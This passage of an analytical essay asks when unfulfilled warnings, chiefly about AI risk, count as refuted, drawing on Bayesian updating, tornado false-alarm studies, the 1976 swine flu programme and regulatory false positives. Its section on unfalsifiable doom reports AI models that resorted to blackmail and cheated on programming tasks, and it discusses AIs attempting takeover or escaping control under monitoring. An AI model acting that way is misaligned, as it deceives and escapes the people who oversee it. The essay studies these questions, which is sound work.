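or about 9%. Bertrand Russell's prophecy, one of the four in Bailey's article, can be treated in the same way. It gave humanity a 25% chance of surviving the century. Someone who had been evenly divided between Russell's view and the view that survival was practically certain should have ended the century with a credence of 20% in Russell's.

*Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, an essay on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, makes the same point about political fears. Some people worried that each new type of weapon sent to Ukraine might lead Russia to use a nuclear weapon. Someone who starts with even odds between two theories, one putting that chance at 2% per type of weapon and the other at zero, should lower the first only to 48.5% after three deliveries without a nuclear strike. Alexander contrasts this with an invented pundit, Penny Panic,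 who says before every American election that the Republicans will set up a dictatorship if they win. If Penny puts the chance at 2%, listeners should lose trust in her slowly. If she puts it at 90% every time, they should lose almost all trust in her after three Republican victories without a dictatorship. A listener who started with even odds between her figure and a negligible chance would then give hers a probability of about 0.1%.

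This calculation can't be done for the pause letter or the extinction statement, because neither gave a probability for any period. A signatory could have held the 5% view, the 0.1% view or neither. People who say that three quiet years refute these texts must be assuming that the texts gave a high probability for that period. The quiet years haven't made the texts less credible, but only because the texts predicted so little that could be checked. A vague warning is also less useful to a government, which must supply its own probability before comparing it with C/L.

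### Danger that grows with the technology

Few of the people who warned about AI thought the chance of disaster was the same every year. The warnings published in 2023 were mainly about later, more capable systems, so how much the quiet years count against these warnings depends on which systems existed in those years.

Alexander compares the situation to a patient trying an experimental drug. The doctor advises against taking 100 mg because nobody knows whether it is safe. The patient takes it and is fine. The same happens at 250 mg and 500 mg. By now the patient thinks the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. Each warning was reasonable, because every drug is toxic at some dose and nobody knew the toxic dose of this one. The earlier results showed that the smaller doses were safe for this patient, but gave little evidence about 1,000 mg.

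The yearly calculation can allow for a risk that changes as AI systems improve. Suppose the alarming view puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.5% in the first year and doubles it every year, so that it reaches 16% in the sixth, while the rival view puts it at 0.1% every year. Someone who starts with 50% credence in the alarming view should lower it to 49% after three years without a catastrophe, and to 42% after six. If the danger was zero until a certain kind of system appeared, the years before that should not change anyone's credence.

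Astral Codex Ten applies the argument to SB 1047, the California bill. According to the essay, some opponents saw no reason to listen to safety advocates' worries about models trained with 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, because the advocates had worried about 10<sup>23</sup> and then 10<sup>24</sup> and been wrong both times. Alexander answers that it would be surprising if AI never became able to hack important systems or help terrorists. He argues that the only question is when, and that each step is worth checking even though the first few checks will probably find nothing.

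The argument works only if there is independent reason to think the danger rises. A drug gets more toxic as the dose increases, but Alexander says nothing makes a dictatorship more likely with each election, so Penny cannot use the same defence. There is good reason to expect more capable AI systems to be able to do more damage. It is less clear that the risk must rise with capability, since methods of controlling the systems may also improve.

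The argument is also easy to abuse. If every year without the predicted harm shows only that the dangerous systems have not arrived yet, no number of such years could count against the warning. People who issue warnings can avoid this by describing the systems they fear beforehand, so that others can tell when those systems exist. Anderljung and colleagues partly did this when they referred to the next generation of models. On that description, years without harm would begin to count against the warning once GPT-4's successors arrived.

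At the rate in METR's latest update, the best models' time horizon grows about tenfold a year. Most of the catastrophe-free period since 2023 therefore passed with much weaker models than those in use at the end of 2026. That record is good evidence that the weaker models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe as people used them, with whatever safeguards were in place. The most capable models of late 2026 have been in use for only weeks or months.

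### When no one would be left to count

People will always find an unbroken record of human survival, however dangerous the world has been, because nobody can observe human extinction. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue that this makes estimates of extinction risk too low when they are based on the historical record. They use "anthropic shadow" to mean the part of the possible past that observers cannot see because they would not exist if it had happened.

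Ćirković and colleagues illustrate this with a giant volcanic eruption. Suppose the chance of an eruption in a certain period is 50%, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving one. Of 1,000 planets like Earth, 500 will have an eruption, and people will survive on 50 of these and on all 500 of the others. Of the 550 planets where people survive to study the geological record, only 50, or about 9%, had an eruption. The true chance, 50%, is 5.5 times as high. This factor grows without limit as the chance of survival approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that "we should have no confidence" in estimates based on history for events that would certainly kill everyone.

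The argument that human survival biases the evidence of past disasters mainly concerns natural hazards, such as asteroids and supernovae. If a 100-kilometre asteroid had struck in the past million years, no humans would be alive to find its crater. The remedy is to use evidence that does not depend on human survival, such as telescope surveys of asteroids near the Earth. By the same reasoning, someone worried about AI could say that years without extinction prove nothing, and that only direct study of AI systems can show how dangerous they are.

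*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024), a working paper by an Oxford philosopher, argues that this is a mistake. The calculation with the planets starts from the true chance of an eruption and works out what survivors will find. People estimating the danger have to reason in the other direction, from what they find to the true chance. Their survival is also evidence, because humanity is much more likely to last through many periods if deadly eruptions are rare. Thomas shows that this effect exactly offsets the one that Ćirković and colleagues describe, so the rate of eruptions in the record is a good guide to the true rate.

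Suppose that humanity has lived through 11 periods and geologists find one eruption, an observed rate of about 9%. Survivors would see about that rate if the true rate were 50%, but humanity would then very probably have died out long ago. The whole record, with one eruption that people survived and ten periods without any, is about 70 times as likely if the true rate is 9% as if it is 50%, so the geologists should not conclude that it is 50%.

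Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies the Earth from far enough away to survive an eruption that killed everyone on it. She sees that humanity has survived and concludes that deadly eruptions are rare. A human with the same geological evidence should reach the same conclusion, since learning "I am the human and not the Martian" gives no information about volcanoes. It doesn't matter that the human could not have seen a different result, because what people should believe depends on the evidence they have. Thomas expects some philosophers to object to using known chances in the ordinary way without first asking how likely one was to exist at all.

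If Thomas is right, the calculation about quiet years applies to extinction as it does to other catastrophes, and three quiet years lower the probability of the 5% view from 50% to 46%. If we could learn nothing from having survived, it would stay at 50%. The difference is small over three years but very large for dated warnings. If survival were no evidence, someone who had given a 90% chance of extinction by 2026 could say that everyone's survival didn't count against the forecast. That is hard to believe, which is a reason to side with Thomas. The problem arises only for harms that leave no observers. A devastating cyberattack or an engineered epidemic would leave plenty of people to record it, so its absence is ordinary evidence on either theory.

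### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

The cost-loss rule also assumes that people keep responding to warnings. If false alarms make them stop, each one does harm that the rule doesn't count, and a warning that looked justified may do more harm than good. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect. Much of the best evidence on it comes from tornado warnings in the United States, about three-quarters of which are false alarms.

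Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared parts of the United States with different shares of false alarms, using tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Other things being equal, where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher. They estimate that the national fall in false alarms over the period reduced deaths by 4% to 11%. These effects are substantial but much milder than in the fable of the boy who cried wolf, where people stop responding altogether.

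Deaths are an indirect measure, because they do not show who heard a warning and ignored it. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues used interviews held within a month of severe storms to study what people did. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter, but they did not seem to notice the false alarms. On a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (very frequent), 64.8% of respondents rated false alarms in their area at 1 or 2, although more than half of warnings in most areas were false alarms. Whether people took shelter did not depend on how common they believed false alarms to be. False alarms that people hardly notice seem unlikely to wear down their trust, and the counties may have differed in some other way. Trainor and colleagues urge "significant caution" about the result.

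A larger study found no such effect. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) matched four online surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern states with official records for each county. Neither the share of false alarms nor the number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were more likely to act, the opposite of a cry-wolf effect. But people were reporting their own behaviour, and the counties had rather similar records. The average share of false alarms was almost 90%, and about 30% of the participants lived in counties where every warning in the previous five years had been false. The surveys therefore provide little evidence about what happens when false alarms are rare.

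Research on other hazards is mixed too. Trainor and colleagues cite studies of hurricanes and floods that found no cry-wolf effect, and Lim and colleagues cite one in which fewer false alarms did not make people significantly more likely to heed winter weather warnings. Another study they cite found that both false alarms and missed tornadoes lowered people's trust in the National Weather Service. Much of this fits a distinction Mackie (2023) draws in *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, a briefing note from University College London. Mackie writes that people usually respond just as well to the next warning after a single false alarm if they understand why it came to nothing, but that warnings about a hazard become less effective over time when most of them are false.

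If there is a cry-wolf effect, forecasters may have to hold some warnings back. Roulston and Smith changed their model so that fewer people act on warnings as the threshold for issuing them gets lower. If a precaution costs 1% of the loss and people are only mildly intolerant of false alarms, about 40% of them respond when the threshold is a probability of 1%, and about 79% when it is 30%. If all probabilities are equally common, 30% is the best threshold, and moving to it cuts the expected cost by about half. When high probabilities are very rare and people are very intolerant of false alarms, adjusting the threshold hardly helps, because people ignore nearly every warning that forecasters could give.

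According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, American tornado forecasters have raised their threshold for issuing warnings in recent years, and as a result they miss more tornadoes and give people less time to take cover. Simmons told the newspaper that reducing false alarms still had merit. But his study with Sutter found that false alarms and shorter notice have about equal effects on casualties, so forecasters could not save lives by trading one for the other.

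Roulston and Smith would rather forecasters state the probability and let people decide for themselves. A forecaster who says "30%" doesn't have to guess how much a precaution would burden each listener or how many false alarms that listener will tolerate.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus worries that warnings about AI have already used up some of the public's trust. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus fears a "boy-who-cried wolf situation" when artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across the board, does arrive. Marcus still calls for much more work on AI safety and says that even 10 or 20 years would not be long to prepare. The essay criticizes people who said that AGI was only two or three years away. Confident claims with near dates are the most likely to damage the credibility of those who make them, because quiet years count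 most against such claims. But the rapid progress of 2026 has made those short timelines look less far-fetched than Marcus thought they were.

Marcus gives no evidence that anyone has stopped listening. According to the essay, governments took the talk of imminent AGI too seriously and became so eager for the technology that they began to use unreliable systems in war. The tornado studies cannot settle whether failed AI warnings make people stop listening either. People in Alabama may hear several warnings a year and lose a few minutes each time, whereas a government deciding on AI rules hears a few dozen experts argue for years about something that has never happened. The public will probably not distinguish between those experts. If one predicts AGI within two years with 90% confidence and is wrong, a colleague who gave a 2% chance of catastrophe may lose credibility as well, although a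 few years without a catastrophe are almost no evidence against the 2% estimate.

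## When is a warning proved wrong, rather than its risk not coming about?

If no harm follows a warning, the warning may have been wrong about the hazard, its probability or its timing, or the risk may have been real but not led to harm. Distinguishing these cases takes evidence other than the absence of harm. Most warnings also contain several claims, and evidence that refutes one may not refute the others.

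### Four claims in one warning

Suppose a water engineer warns that within two years, AI models will be able to break into the computers that run a city's waterworks. Someone could then use a model to stop the pumps and leave the city without water for weeks. The engineer estimates a 20% chance that this will happen to a large city within five years if governments do nothing, and concludes that they should make developers test every new model for this ability and hold back any model that has it.

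The engineer claims that a capability will arise, that it can cause harm by a particular mechanism, that the harm has a certain probability within a certain period, and that a particular measure is worth its cost. In a warning about a chemical or a virus, the first claim is instead that people will be exposed to the hazard.

Testers can check the capability claim after two years by having the best models try to break into a copy of a waterworks' computer system. If skilled testers try hard and no model gets in, the engineer was wrong about the date. If the testers make little effort, a failure proves little, because the model may only have lacked good tools. Even a thorough test doesn't show whether models will gain the ability in the third year.

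Inspectors can check the mechanism before the two years are over. Suppose they visit every large waterworks and find that the staff can switch the pumps to manual control within an hour. Even if a model broke in as easily as the engineer feared, the city would still have water. That finding would refute the warning even if a flood cut off a city's water the following year, because harm of the predicted kind does not prove a warning right if it came about in another way.

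The probability claim is the hardest to refute. If the engineer is right, there is still an 80% chance of five years without an attack. The table shows how five such years should change the beliefs of someone who began with even odds between the engineer's figure and the view that the danger is practically zero.

| Stated chance of harm within five years | Chance of five quiet years if that figure is right | Credence in the figure after five quiet years |
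|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 49% |
| 20% | 80% | 44% |
| 50% | 50% | 33% |
| 95% | 5% | 5% |

Only the 95% warning is in serious doubt. Other evidence could cast more doubt on the 20% figure, such as a discovery that the engineer had calculated it from a list that counted each past attack three times. A series of similar forecasts would also help test it. If the engineer had given a 20% chance for each of 50 cities, and the risks were independent, the odds against all 50 escaping would be about 70,000 to one.

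Refuting the advice requires evidence about costs. Suppose an attack would cost $2 billion, and the testing rule would cost $100 million over the five years and halve the risk. At the engineer's estimate of 20%, the rule would prevent an expected loss of 0.2 × 0.5 × $2 billion, or $200 million, and be worth its cost. But if attackers could download a model from a country without the rule, it might prevent only a tenth of the risk, or $40 million. The advice would then be bad even though the engineer was right about the danger. The advice could also be good even though the engineer exaggerated the danger. If the rule does halve the risk, it is worth its cost at any probability above 10%, including a true chance of 12%.

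So five years without an attack is, on its own, weak evidence of whether the engineer was right about the models, the pumps or the rule.

### Counting false alarms in health and environmental rules

Regulators of chemicals, food and medicines have faced this problem for much longer than regulators of AI. Critics of precaution say it produces many rules against trivial or nonexistent risks. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), looked for such cases. The agency's earlier volume, published in 2001, covered warnings that governments had ignored, with serious harm as a result. While preparing it, the editors asked industry representatives for examples of precaution that had proved unnecessary, and received none that they considered suitable.

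Hansen and Tickner define a regulatory false positive by two conditions. First, the authorities suspected that an activity posed a risk and adopted measures to reduce it, such as bans, restrictions or compulsory labels. A decision to do more research does not count as a measure. Second, later scientific evidence gives at least "high confidence" that the activity did not pose the suspected risk. They took this phrase from a scale that climate scientists use, where it means 67% to 95% confidence.

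They searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had called a false positive, most from a few works. For each case they consulted reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then national reviews if there were no recent international ones, and finally journal articles. They usually rejected the claim that a case was a false positive if expert bodies disagreed about it, unless they found an explanation for the disagreement that most scientists in the field accepted.

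| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain, which damaged some mountain forests in the eastern United States |
| Undecided | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours, with too little evidence about use for more than ten years |
| Alarm that led to no rule | 11 | The measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power, where critics discussed accidents and leaks but not waste |
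| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat, which prevent botulism but can form substances that cause cancer |
| Regulatory false positive | 4 | Saccharin and cancer |

About a third of the alleged false alarms were real risks, and slightly more than a third were undecided. Saccharin was one of the false positives. The United States required a warning label for it in 1977 because it caused bladder cancer in rats, but scientists later found that it does so by a mechanism that appears not to operate in humans. Irradiated food was another false positive. American regulators withdrew their approval of irradiated canned bacon in 1968, after animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving young, and they approved no further uses until the 1980s. The World Health Organization concluded in 1981 that food irradiated up to a set dose was safe to eat.

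The third was Southern corn leaf blight. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture decided the country should plant more corn because it expected the blight to return and destroy much of the harvest. The blight returned but did far less damage than the year before, probably because of the weather. The last of the four was a plan to vaccinate the entire American population.

### The swine flu programme of 1976

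In January 1976 many recruits fell ill at Fort Dix, an army training camp in New Jersey. One refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. On 12 February the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal agency that tracks epidemics, found that he and three others had had swine flu. Further tests brought the number of sick men to 13 and suggested that as many as 500 recruits had caught the virus, so it was passing from person to person. By March nobody had found it spreading among people anywhere else.

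*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), a review commissioned by a later health secretary, explains why such a small outbreak caused alarm. Experts believed that a similar virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about half a million Americans. Nobody under 50 was likely to be immune to the new virus. Its surface proteins differed from those of the flu then in circulation, and leading experts assumed that a pandemic always follows such a change. Some also believed that pandemics came roughly every 11 years, as in 1946, 1957 and 1968, though the evidence for this was weak.

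The CDC's vaccine advisers met on 10 March. Edwin Kilbourne, a prominent flu specialist, thought a pandemic very likely. Most of the others privately put the chance somewhere between 2% and 20%, but they gave no figures at the meeting and told Neustadt and Fineberg only afterwards. Few expected the disease to be as severe as in 1918. By 13 March the CDC's director, David Sencer, had written a memorandum describing a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu. Two days later the health secretary, David Mathews, wrote to the government's budget director that, according to projections, the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976". Mathews thus presented a pandemic of 1918 severity as certain, though most of the advisers had put the chance of any pandemic at 20% or less.

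Russell Alexander, one of the advisers, had asked at what point they should stop preparing to vaccinate everybody and store the vaccine instead. Nobody answered. Sencer's staff had already rejected storage because a vaccine takes two weeks to give immunity, and in that time flu could spread through a city and travel elsewhere by air. On 24 March President Gerald Ford asked a room of scientists to raise their hands if they supported vaccination. They all did, and nobody spoke when he asked for objections. One of them later regretted not saying that the country should wait until it was sure the threat was real.

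Congress provided $135 million. The programme then stalled for months because the manufacturers could not get insurance, until Congress agreed in August that people should bring any injury claims against the federal government. Vaccination began on 1 October. Ten days later, three people over 70 with heart conditions died shortly after vaccination at the same Pittsburgh clinic. Nine states stopped vaccinating, although tests found nothing wrong with the vaccine. Among tens of millions of people, some were bound to die of other causes soon after an injection, and Neustadt and Fineberg think officials should have prepared the public for this.

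A side effect of the vaccine ended the programme. By mid-December the CDC had received reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease that can cause paralysis, and six of those people had died. According to Hansen and Tickner, the disease affected between one in 100,000 and one in 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. The government suspended vaccination on 16 December, after more than 40 million people had received the vaccine. That autumn, doctors found only one case of swine flu in the country that they could not trace directly to pigs.

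The federal government had spent more than $100 million on the programme, and state and local agencies about $24 million. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed, and the government paid $83 million in compensation. Its legal and administrative expenses probably brought the cost of the lawsuits to about $100 million. The programme also improved the country's system for detecting disease outbreaks and added to knowledge of Guillain-Barré syndrome.

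### A false positive is not always a bad decision

The quiet winter refuted Mathews, who had written that the virus would kill a million people that year. It was only weak evidence against an adviser who put the chance of a pandemic at 20%, because that adviser already thought a quiet winter four times as likely as a pandemic. Experiments gave better evidence against the advisers. British researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, and only four developed symptoms, all minor. A study of monkeys also pointed to a mild disease. These results bear on how the virus spreads and how ill it makes people, which a quiet winter cannot show directly.

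To judge the decision, one has to go back to March 1976. The pandemic of 1968 had killed about 33,000 Americans and cost the economy $3.9 billion, and that of 1957 had killed about 70,000 and cost $7 billion. If vaccination could prevent half of a loss like that of 1968, spending $135 million was worthwhile if the chance of a pandemic was above

135 ÷ (0.5 × 3,900) = 0.07

or 7%. For a loss like that of 1957, the threshold was about 4%. Both figures are inside the advisers' range of 2% to 20%, so vaccination was a reasonable precaution for some of them and too expensive for others. With the lawsuits and the states' spending, the thresholds rise to about 11% and 6%. These are rough sums, and they ignore inflation, which would lower the thresholds. They are still enough to show that a sensible person could have supported the programme. Hansen and Tickner also think it "not at all obvious",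 even in hindsight, that the decision was wrong.

The government could nevertheless have made this decision better. Manufacturers had to start growing the vaccine in eggs that spring for it to be ready by winter, but officials could have ordered it without yet deciding to inject everybody. They could also have agreed on what would make them stop, such as a summer with no new cases anywhere. Waiting for an outbreak before vaccinating would have been risky, for the reasons Sencer's staff gave, but it was not the only alternative. Neustadt and Fineberg count among the programme's main failings that officials committed themselves to more than they had to and made no plans for reconsidering. They admit to writing with the benefit of hindsight, but these would have been failings even if the pandemic had come, though hardly anyone would then have commissioned a review to find them.

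The saccharin label is an easier case. As Hansen and Tickner point out, nobody in 1977 could have known that the cancer mechanism was specific to rats. The label was a false positive, but it was a defensible decision given what people knew at the time.

### Are false positives really so rare?

Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false positives is no reason to avoid precaution where it is warranted. Their study is good evidence for the narrower claim that many stories of foolish regulation turn out to be unsupported when someone checks them. It does not show how often precautionary rules are mistaken, which would require checking how many rules in a representative sample were unnecessary. The 88 cases are a collection of complaints, and nobody knows how many unnecessary rules never attracted one.

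The definition also keeps the number of false positives down. Showing that a risk is absent is very hard, and the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified only one substance as probably not causing cancer in humans. Disputed cases therefore tend to remain undecided. If later research cleared all 32 undecided cases, and regulators had acted on every one, false positives would rise from 4 to 36 of the 88 cases. Of the cases that the study classified as either real risks or false positives, one in eight was a false positive.

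An alarm that led to no rule cannot count as a regulatory false positive. This makes sense in a study of regulation, but it leaves out some harmful mistakes. Large studies found no link between the MMR vaccine and autism, and health agencies never stopped recommending the vaccine, but the alarm still led fewer British parents to vaccinate their children. SB 1047, the California AI bill, can never count either, however harmless AI proves to be, because it was vetoed.

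Critics of precaution object to rules against minor risks as well as imaginary ones, but the definition of a false positive covers only imaginary risks. If a risk was real but tiny, a rule against it would not be a false positive, even if the rule cost a hundred times what it saved. In the case of acid rain, a 1996 assessment for the US government found that pollution had damaged some highly sensitive forests, though most forests were not known to have suffered. Hansen and Tickner call the risk real on that basis, but the finding does not settle whether the harm was as widespread as people had feared or whether the controls were worth their cost. Of the four claims, the study mainly tests exposure and mechanism. Hansen and Tickner say that judging whether a rule is excessive is controversial and highly subjective.

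The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox thinks that even the verdicts of "real risk" are unreliable. His *Regulatory False Positives* (2007) is a response to *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007), the journal article on which the chapter builds. Cox considers the idea of the study excellent but objects that the researchers count many very uncertain risks as real. For example, they treat deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and statistical associations as proven causes. These criteria could classify a nonexistent risk as real, which may be why the researchers found so few false positives.

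Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner replied in the same issue of the journal. In the later chapter, Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might classify some cases differently. They argue that they have set out their criteria so that anyone can repeat the work, and that with so many cases a few changes would not affect the main result. This answers the charge that they misjudged particular cases, but it is a weaker answer to Cox, because an overly generous standard for "real" would affect many cases in the same direction. They also suggest that some complaints came from industries that deliberately spread doubt about the dangers of their products. That may explain why people make false accusations of overregulation, but each accusation still has to be checked on its merits.

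In a Cambridge Network article, the Scientific Alliance accuses the European Environment Agency of pursuing a political mission, and objects especially to the "undecided" verdict on genetically modified crops. The article is careless in places and wrongly lists the MMR vaccine among the undecided cases, when Hansen and Tickner had put it among the alarms that led to no rule. But the agency does openly favour precaution. Its *More or less precaution?*, a chapter of the same volume, criticises scientists who wait for very strong evidence before accepting that something causes harm. There is a good case for acting on weaker evidence when the possible loss is large. That case does not apply to counting past mistakes, where the evidence for "real" and for "false" should meet the same standard.

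A strict reading of the definition would leave even fewer false positives. Saccharin and irradiated food fit it well, because researchers showed that the feared mechanism did not harm people. The blight of 1971 was a real disease that came back in a year when the weather happened to limit it. If a different summer would have ruined the crop, the blight was an unrealized risk. Swine flu falls in between because experiments suggested that the virus was mild, but nobody could show that a pandemic had been impossible.

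### Can anything refute a warning that survives every quiet year?

If quiet years count so little against a warning, one may suspect that nothing could refute it. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this charge against Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the most pessimistic writers on AI. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu have a stake in the matter because they founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that AIs trained by anything like current methods will have goals very different from ours. They argue that once such AIs are more powerful than people, the AIs will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those goals.

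Barnett and colleagues ask for predictions about the AIs that exist now, not for a murderous superintelligence as proof. Without such predictions, they say, Yudkowsky and Soares's theory is "functionally unfalsifiable". Millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting against humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that developers train chatbots to seem friendly, so friendly behaviour reveals little about their goals. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could dismiss any good behaviour this way. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence.

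The comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because people trust the cookies from long experience of coworkers, and nobody has experience of AIs that could defeat humanity. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts the probability that AI will wipe out humanity with John Graunt's 1662 calculation, from London's death records, that about 36 of every 100 children died before the age of six. Anyone could check Graunt's figure by repeating the sums, but there are no such records for extinction by AI. There were none for swine flu at Fort Dix either, and the advisers' odds were also personal judgements, but researchers could study the virus.

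Yudkowsky and Soares cite evidence from present AIs, including a model that resorted to blackmail, a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler", and models that cheated on programming tasks. Barnett and colleagues reply that such behaviour is all too human, so it fits a theory of human-like motives better than one of alien motives. This reply is hard to reconcile with their main charge, that the theory of alien motives is unfalsifiable, because it uses present evidence against that theory. Their stronger complaint is that Yudkowsky and Soares count bad behaviour as support but give good behaviour no weight. By Bayes's rule, if blackmail makes the theory more likely, then a lack of such behaviour must make it less likely, even if only slightly.

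*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has defenders. *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*, a point-by-point reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that AIs may not attempt a takeover unless they know they could succeed. This may be correct, but if weak AIs would behave well whatever their goals, their good behaviour is no evidence of safety, and the theory can't be tested until an AI exists that might succeed. A reader of Barnett and colleagues' essay on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to the demand that only empirical evidence should count. Theoretical arguments can be good, and engineers may rightly condemn a bridge because of a calculation, but they trust the calculation because it has worked for other bridges.

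The dispute therefore depends largely on whether there will be a period in which AIs can resist control in some situations but not in others. Barnett and colleagues expect a long one, and point out that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but cannot take over the world. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a sharp divide between AIs too weak to kill everyone and AIs that would succeed if they tried, so that safety methods must work the first time they matter. If such a period comes, the pessimistic theory should predict serious attempts by AIs to escape control while people can still stop them. Its supporters could say beforehand what attempts they expect, from what kind of system and under what conditions. If those systems arrived and careful monitoring found no such attempts, that would count heavily against the theory, and testing it this way would not require risking extinction.

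Many warnings can be proved wrong. A forecast that gives a disaster a 90% chance of happening by a certain date fails if the date passes without one. A claim that models will soon be able to do something dangerous fails if thorough tests show that they can't. An experiment can also refute a claim about how harm would come about, as happened with saccharin. A low probability for a single event is harder to refute. People can examine the evidence behind it, but whether the event happens will hardly ever prove the number wrong.

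The objection does hold against warnings that AI "could" one day cause a catastrophe, if they name no date, type of system or warning sign. It also holds when people move the date each time it passes, or explain every reassuring result as deception by the AI. Such a warning may still be true, but the fact that nobody can test it is a reason not to be confident in it.

Reassurances about AI have to pass the same tests. If a pessimist and an optimist both expect AI to be capable but harmless next year, next year's events can't show which of them is right, and neither is more to blame for that than the other. A single catastrophe would refute the claim that AI will never cause one, but nothing else would. The claim that the chance is 0.1% a year is about as hard to check as the claim that it is 5%, because it would take decades without a catastrophe to tell them apart.

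## Can a warning prevent the harm it predicts?

The calculations about quiet years have so far left out the possibility that people may act on a warning. A self-negating warning leads people to prevent the harm it predicts. At first glance, the result looks the same as a false alarm, just as a bridge that engineers repaired in time looks much like one that was never going to fall.

### Predictions that change what they predict

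The American sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1936, in *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, that a public prediction about society becomes a new part of the situation and may change what happens, whereas predicting the return of Halley's comet does not alter its orbit. His example was Karl Marx's prediction that wealth would become more concentrated and the masses more miserable. Socialists spread this message, and workers became aware of their weak bargaining position and organised, which Merton thought had slowed or even stopped what Marx predicted. This explanation is plausible, but workers' lives might also have improved for other reasons, such as better machinery.

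The philosopher Hans Jonas drew a moral from this in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979. "The prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming," he wrote, so it would be very unjust to mock the alarmists later because things had not turned out so badly. As he put it, "To have been wrong may have been their merit." Jonas objects to automatic ridicule, but by writing "may" he avoids claiming that every unfulfilled prophecy did some good.

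The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy, in *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*, quotes this passage and adds that people laugh at prophets of doom if the catastrophe doesn't come, while if it does, nobody thanks them and some people may accuse them of causing it.

Dupuy is more interested in why people ignore warnings. He thinks they often know about a danger without believing in it. According to *Diabolical Diagramming* (2022), an article on his philosophy, he attributes this to a common picture of time in which the future has many branches, and drastic action never seems urgent because some of them avoid the catastrophe. His alternative, "enlightened doomsaying", asks people to imagine the catastrophe as part of a fixed future and look back on it from afterwards, to find the will to prevent it. He illustrates this with a parable by the philosopher Günther Anders. Noah,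 tired of warning people who don't listen, dresses in mourning and tells a crowd that they are the dead and that they died tomorrow. That evening a carpenter offers to help build the ark, "so that it may become false".

If the flood is certain, the carpenter cannot make the prophecy false. Dupuy accepts that this is a paradox. His solution, in *Les paradoxes de la prophétie de malheur* (2020), is to announce a future that somehow includes both the catastrophe and its avoidance, with as little weight as possible on the catastrophe. He denies that this weight is a probability. Such an announcement may get people to care, but it is little help in judging a warning. A government can't compare such a weight with the cost of a rule, and it is hard to see what later event could show that the weight was wrong.

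### The preparedness paradox

The preparedness paradox is the mistake of concluding from successful prevention that there was little to prevent. For example, after years without a flood, people behind a levee may come to think their land is naturally safe and build houses on it, so a river high enough to overtop the levee does more damage than it would have before. In 2022 the American commentator Matt Walsh made the same mistake about acid rain and the ozone hole, suggesting that they had never been worth worrying about because people had stopped talking about them.

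The better a safeguard works, the less people see of the danger, but they still see the burdens it imposes just as clearly. Support for it may therefore fall when it is working best.

People often confuse the preparedness paradox with the prevention paradox, which the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose described in 1981. Rose pointed out that most cases of a disease can come from the many people at low or moderate risk, because so few people are at high risk. Suppose that 1,000 people in a city each have a 10% chance of a disease and the other 99,000 have a 1% chance. The high-risk group will have about 100 cases and everyone else about 990. Halving everybody's risk would prevent about 545 cases, but would lower a typical person's risk by only half a percentage point. Rose's paradox is about who benefits from prevention, and doesn't involve anyone misjudging whether the danger was real. During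 the COVID-19 pandemic, many people, including the German virologist Christian Drosten, used Rose's term for the preparedness paradox.

### What a quiet period shows when people have acted

A small model shows how far prevention can excuse a warning that did not come true. Let h be the chance of harm in some period if nobody acts, a the chance that people heed the warning, and e the share of the risk that their action removes. Then

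chance of harm = h × (1 − a × e)

Suppose a warning puts h at 0.4, and someone starts out thinking it equally likely that this figure is right or that there is practically no danger. The last column of the table shows how a period without harm should change that person's beliefs.

| Response to the warning | Chance of no harm if the warning is right | Credence in the warning after no harm |
|---|---|---|
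| People ignore it (a = 0) | 0.60 | 38% |
| Half a chance of action that removes 80% of the risk (a = 0.5, e = 0.8) | 0.76 | 43% |
| Certain action that removes 80% of the risk (a = 1, e = 0.8) | 0.92 | 48% |
| Certain action that removes the whole risk (a = 1, e = 1) | 1.00 | 50% |

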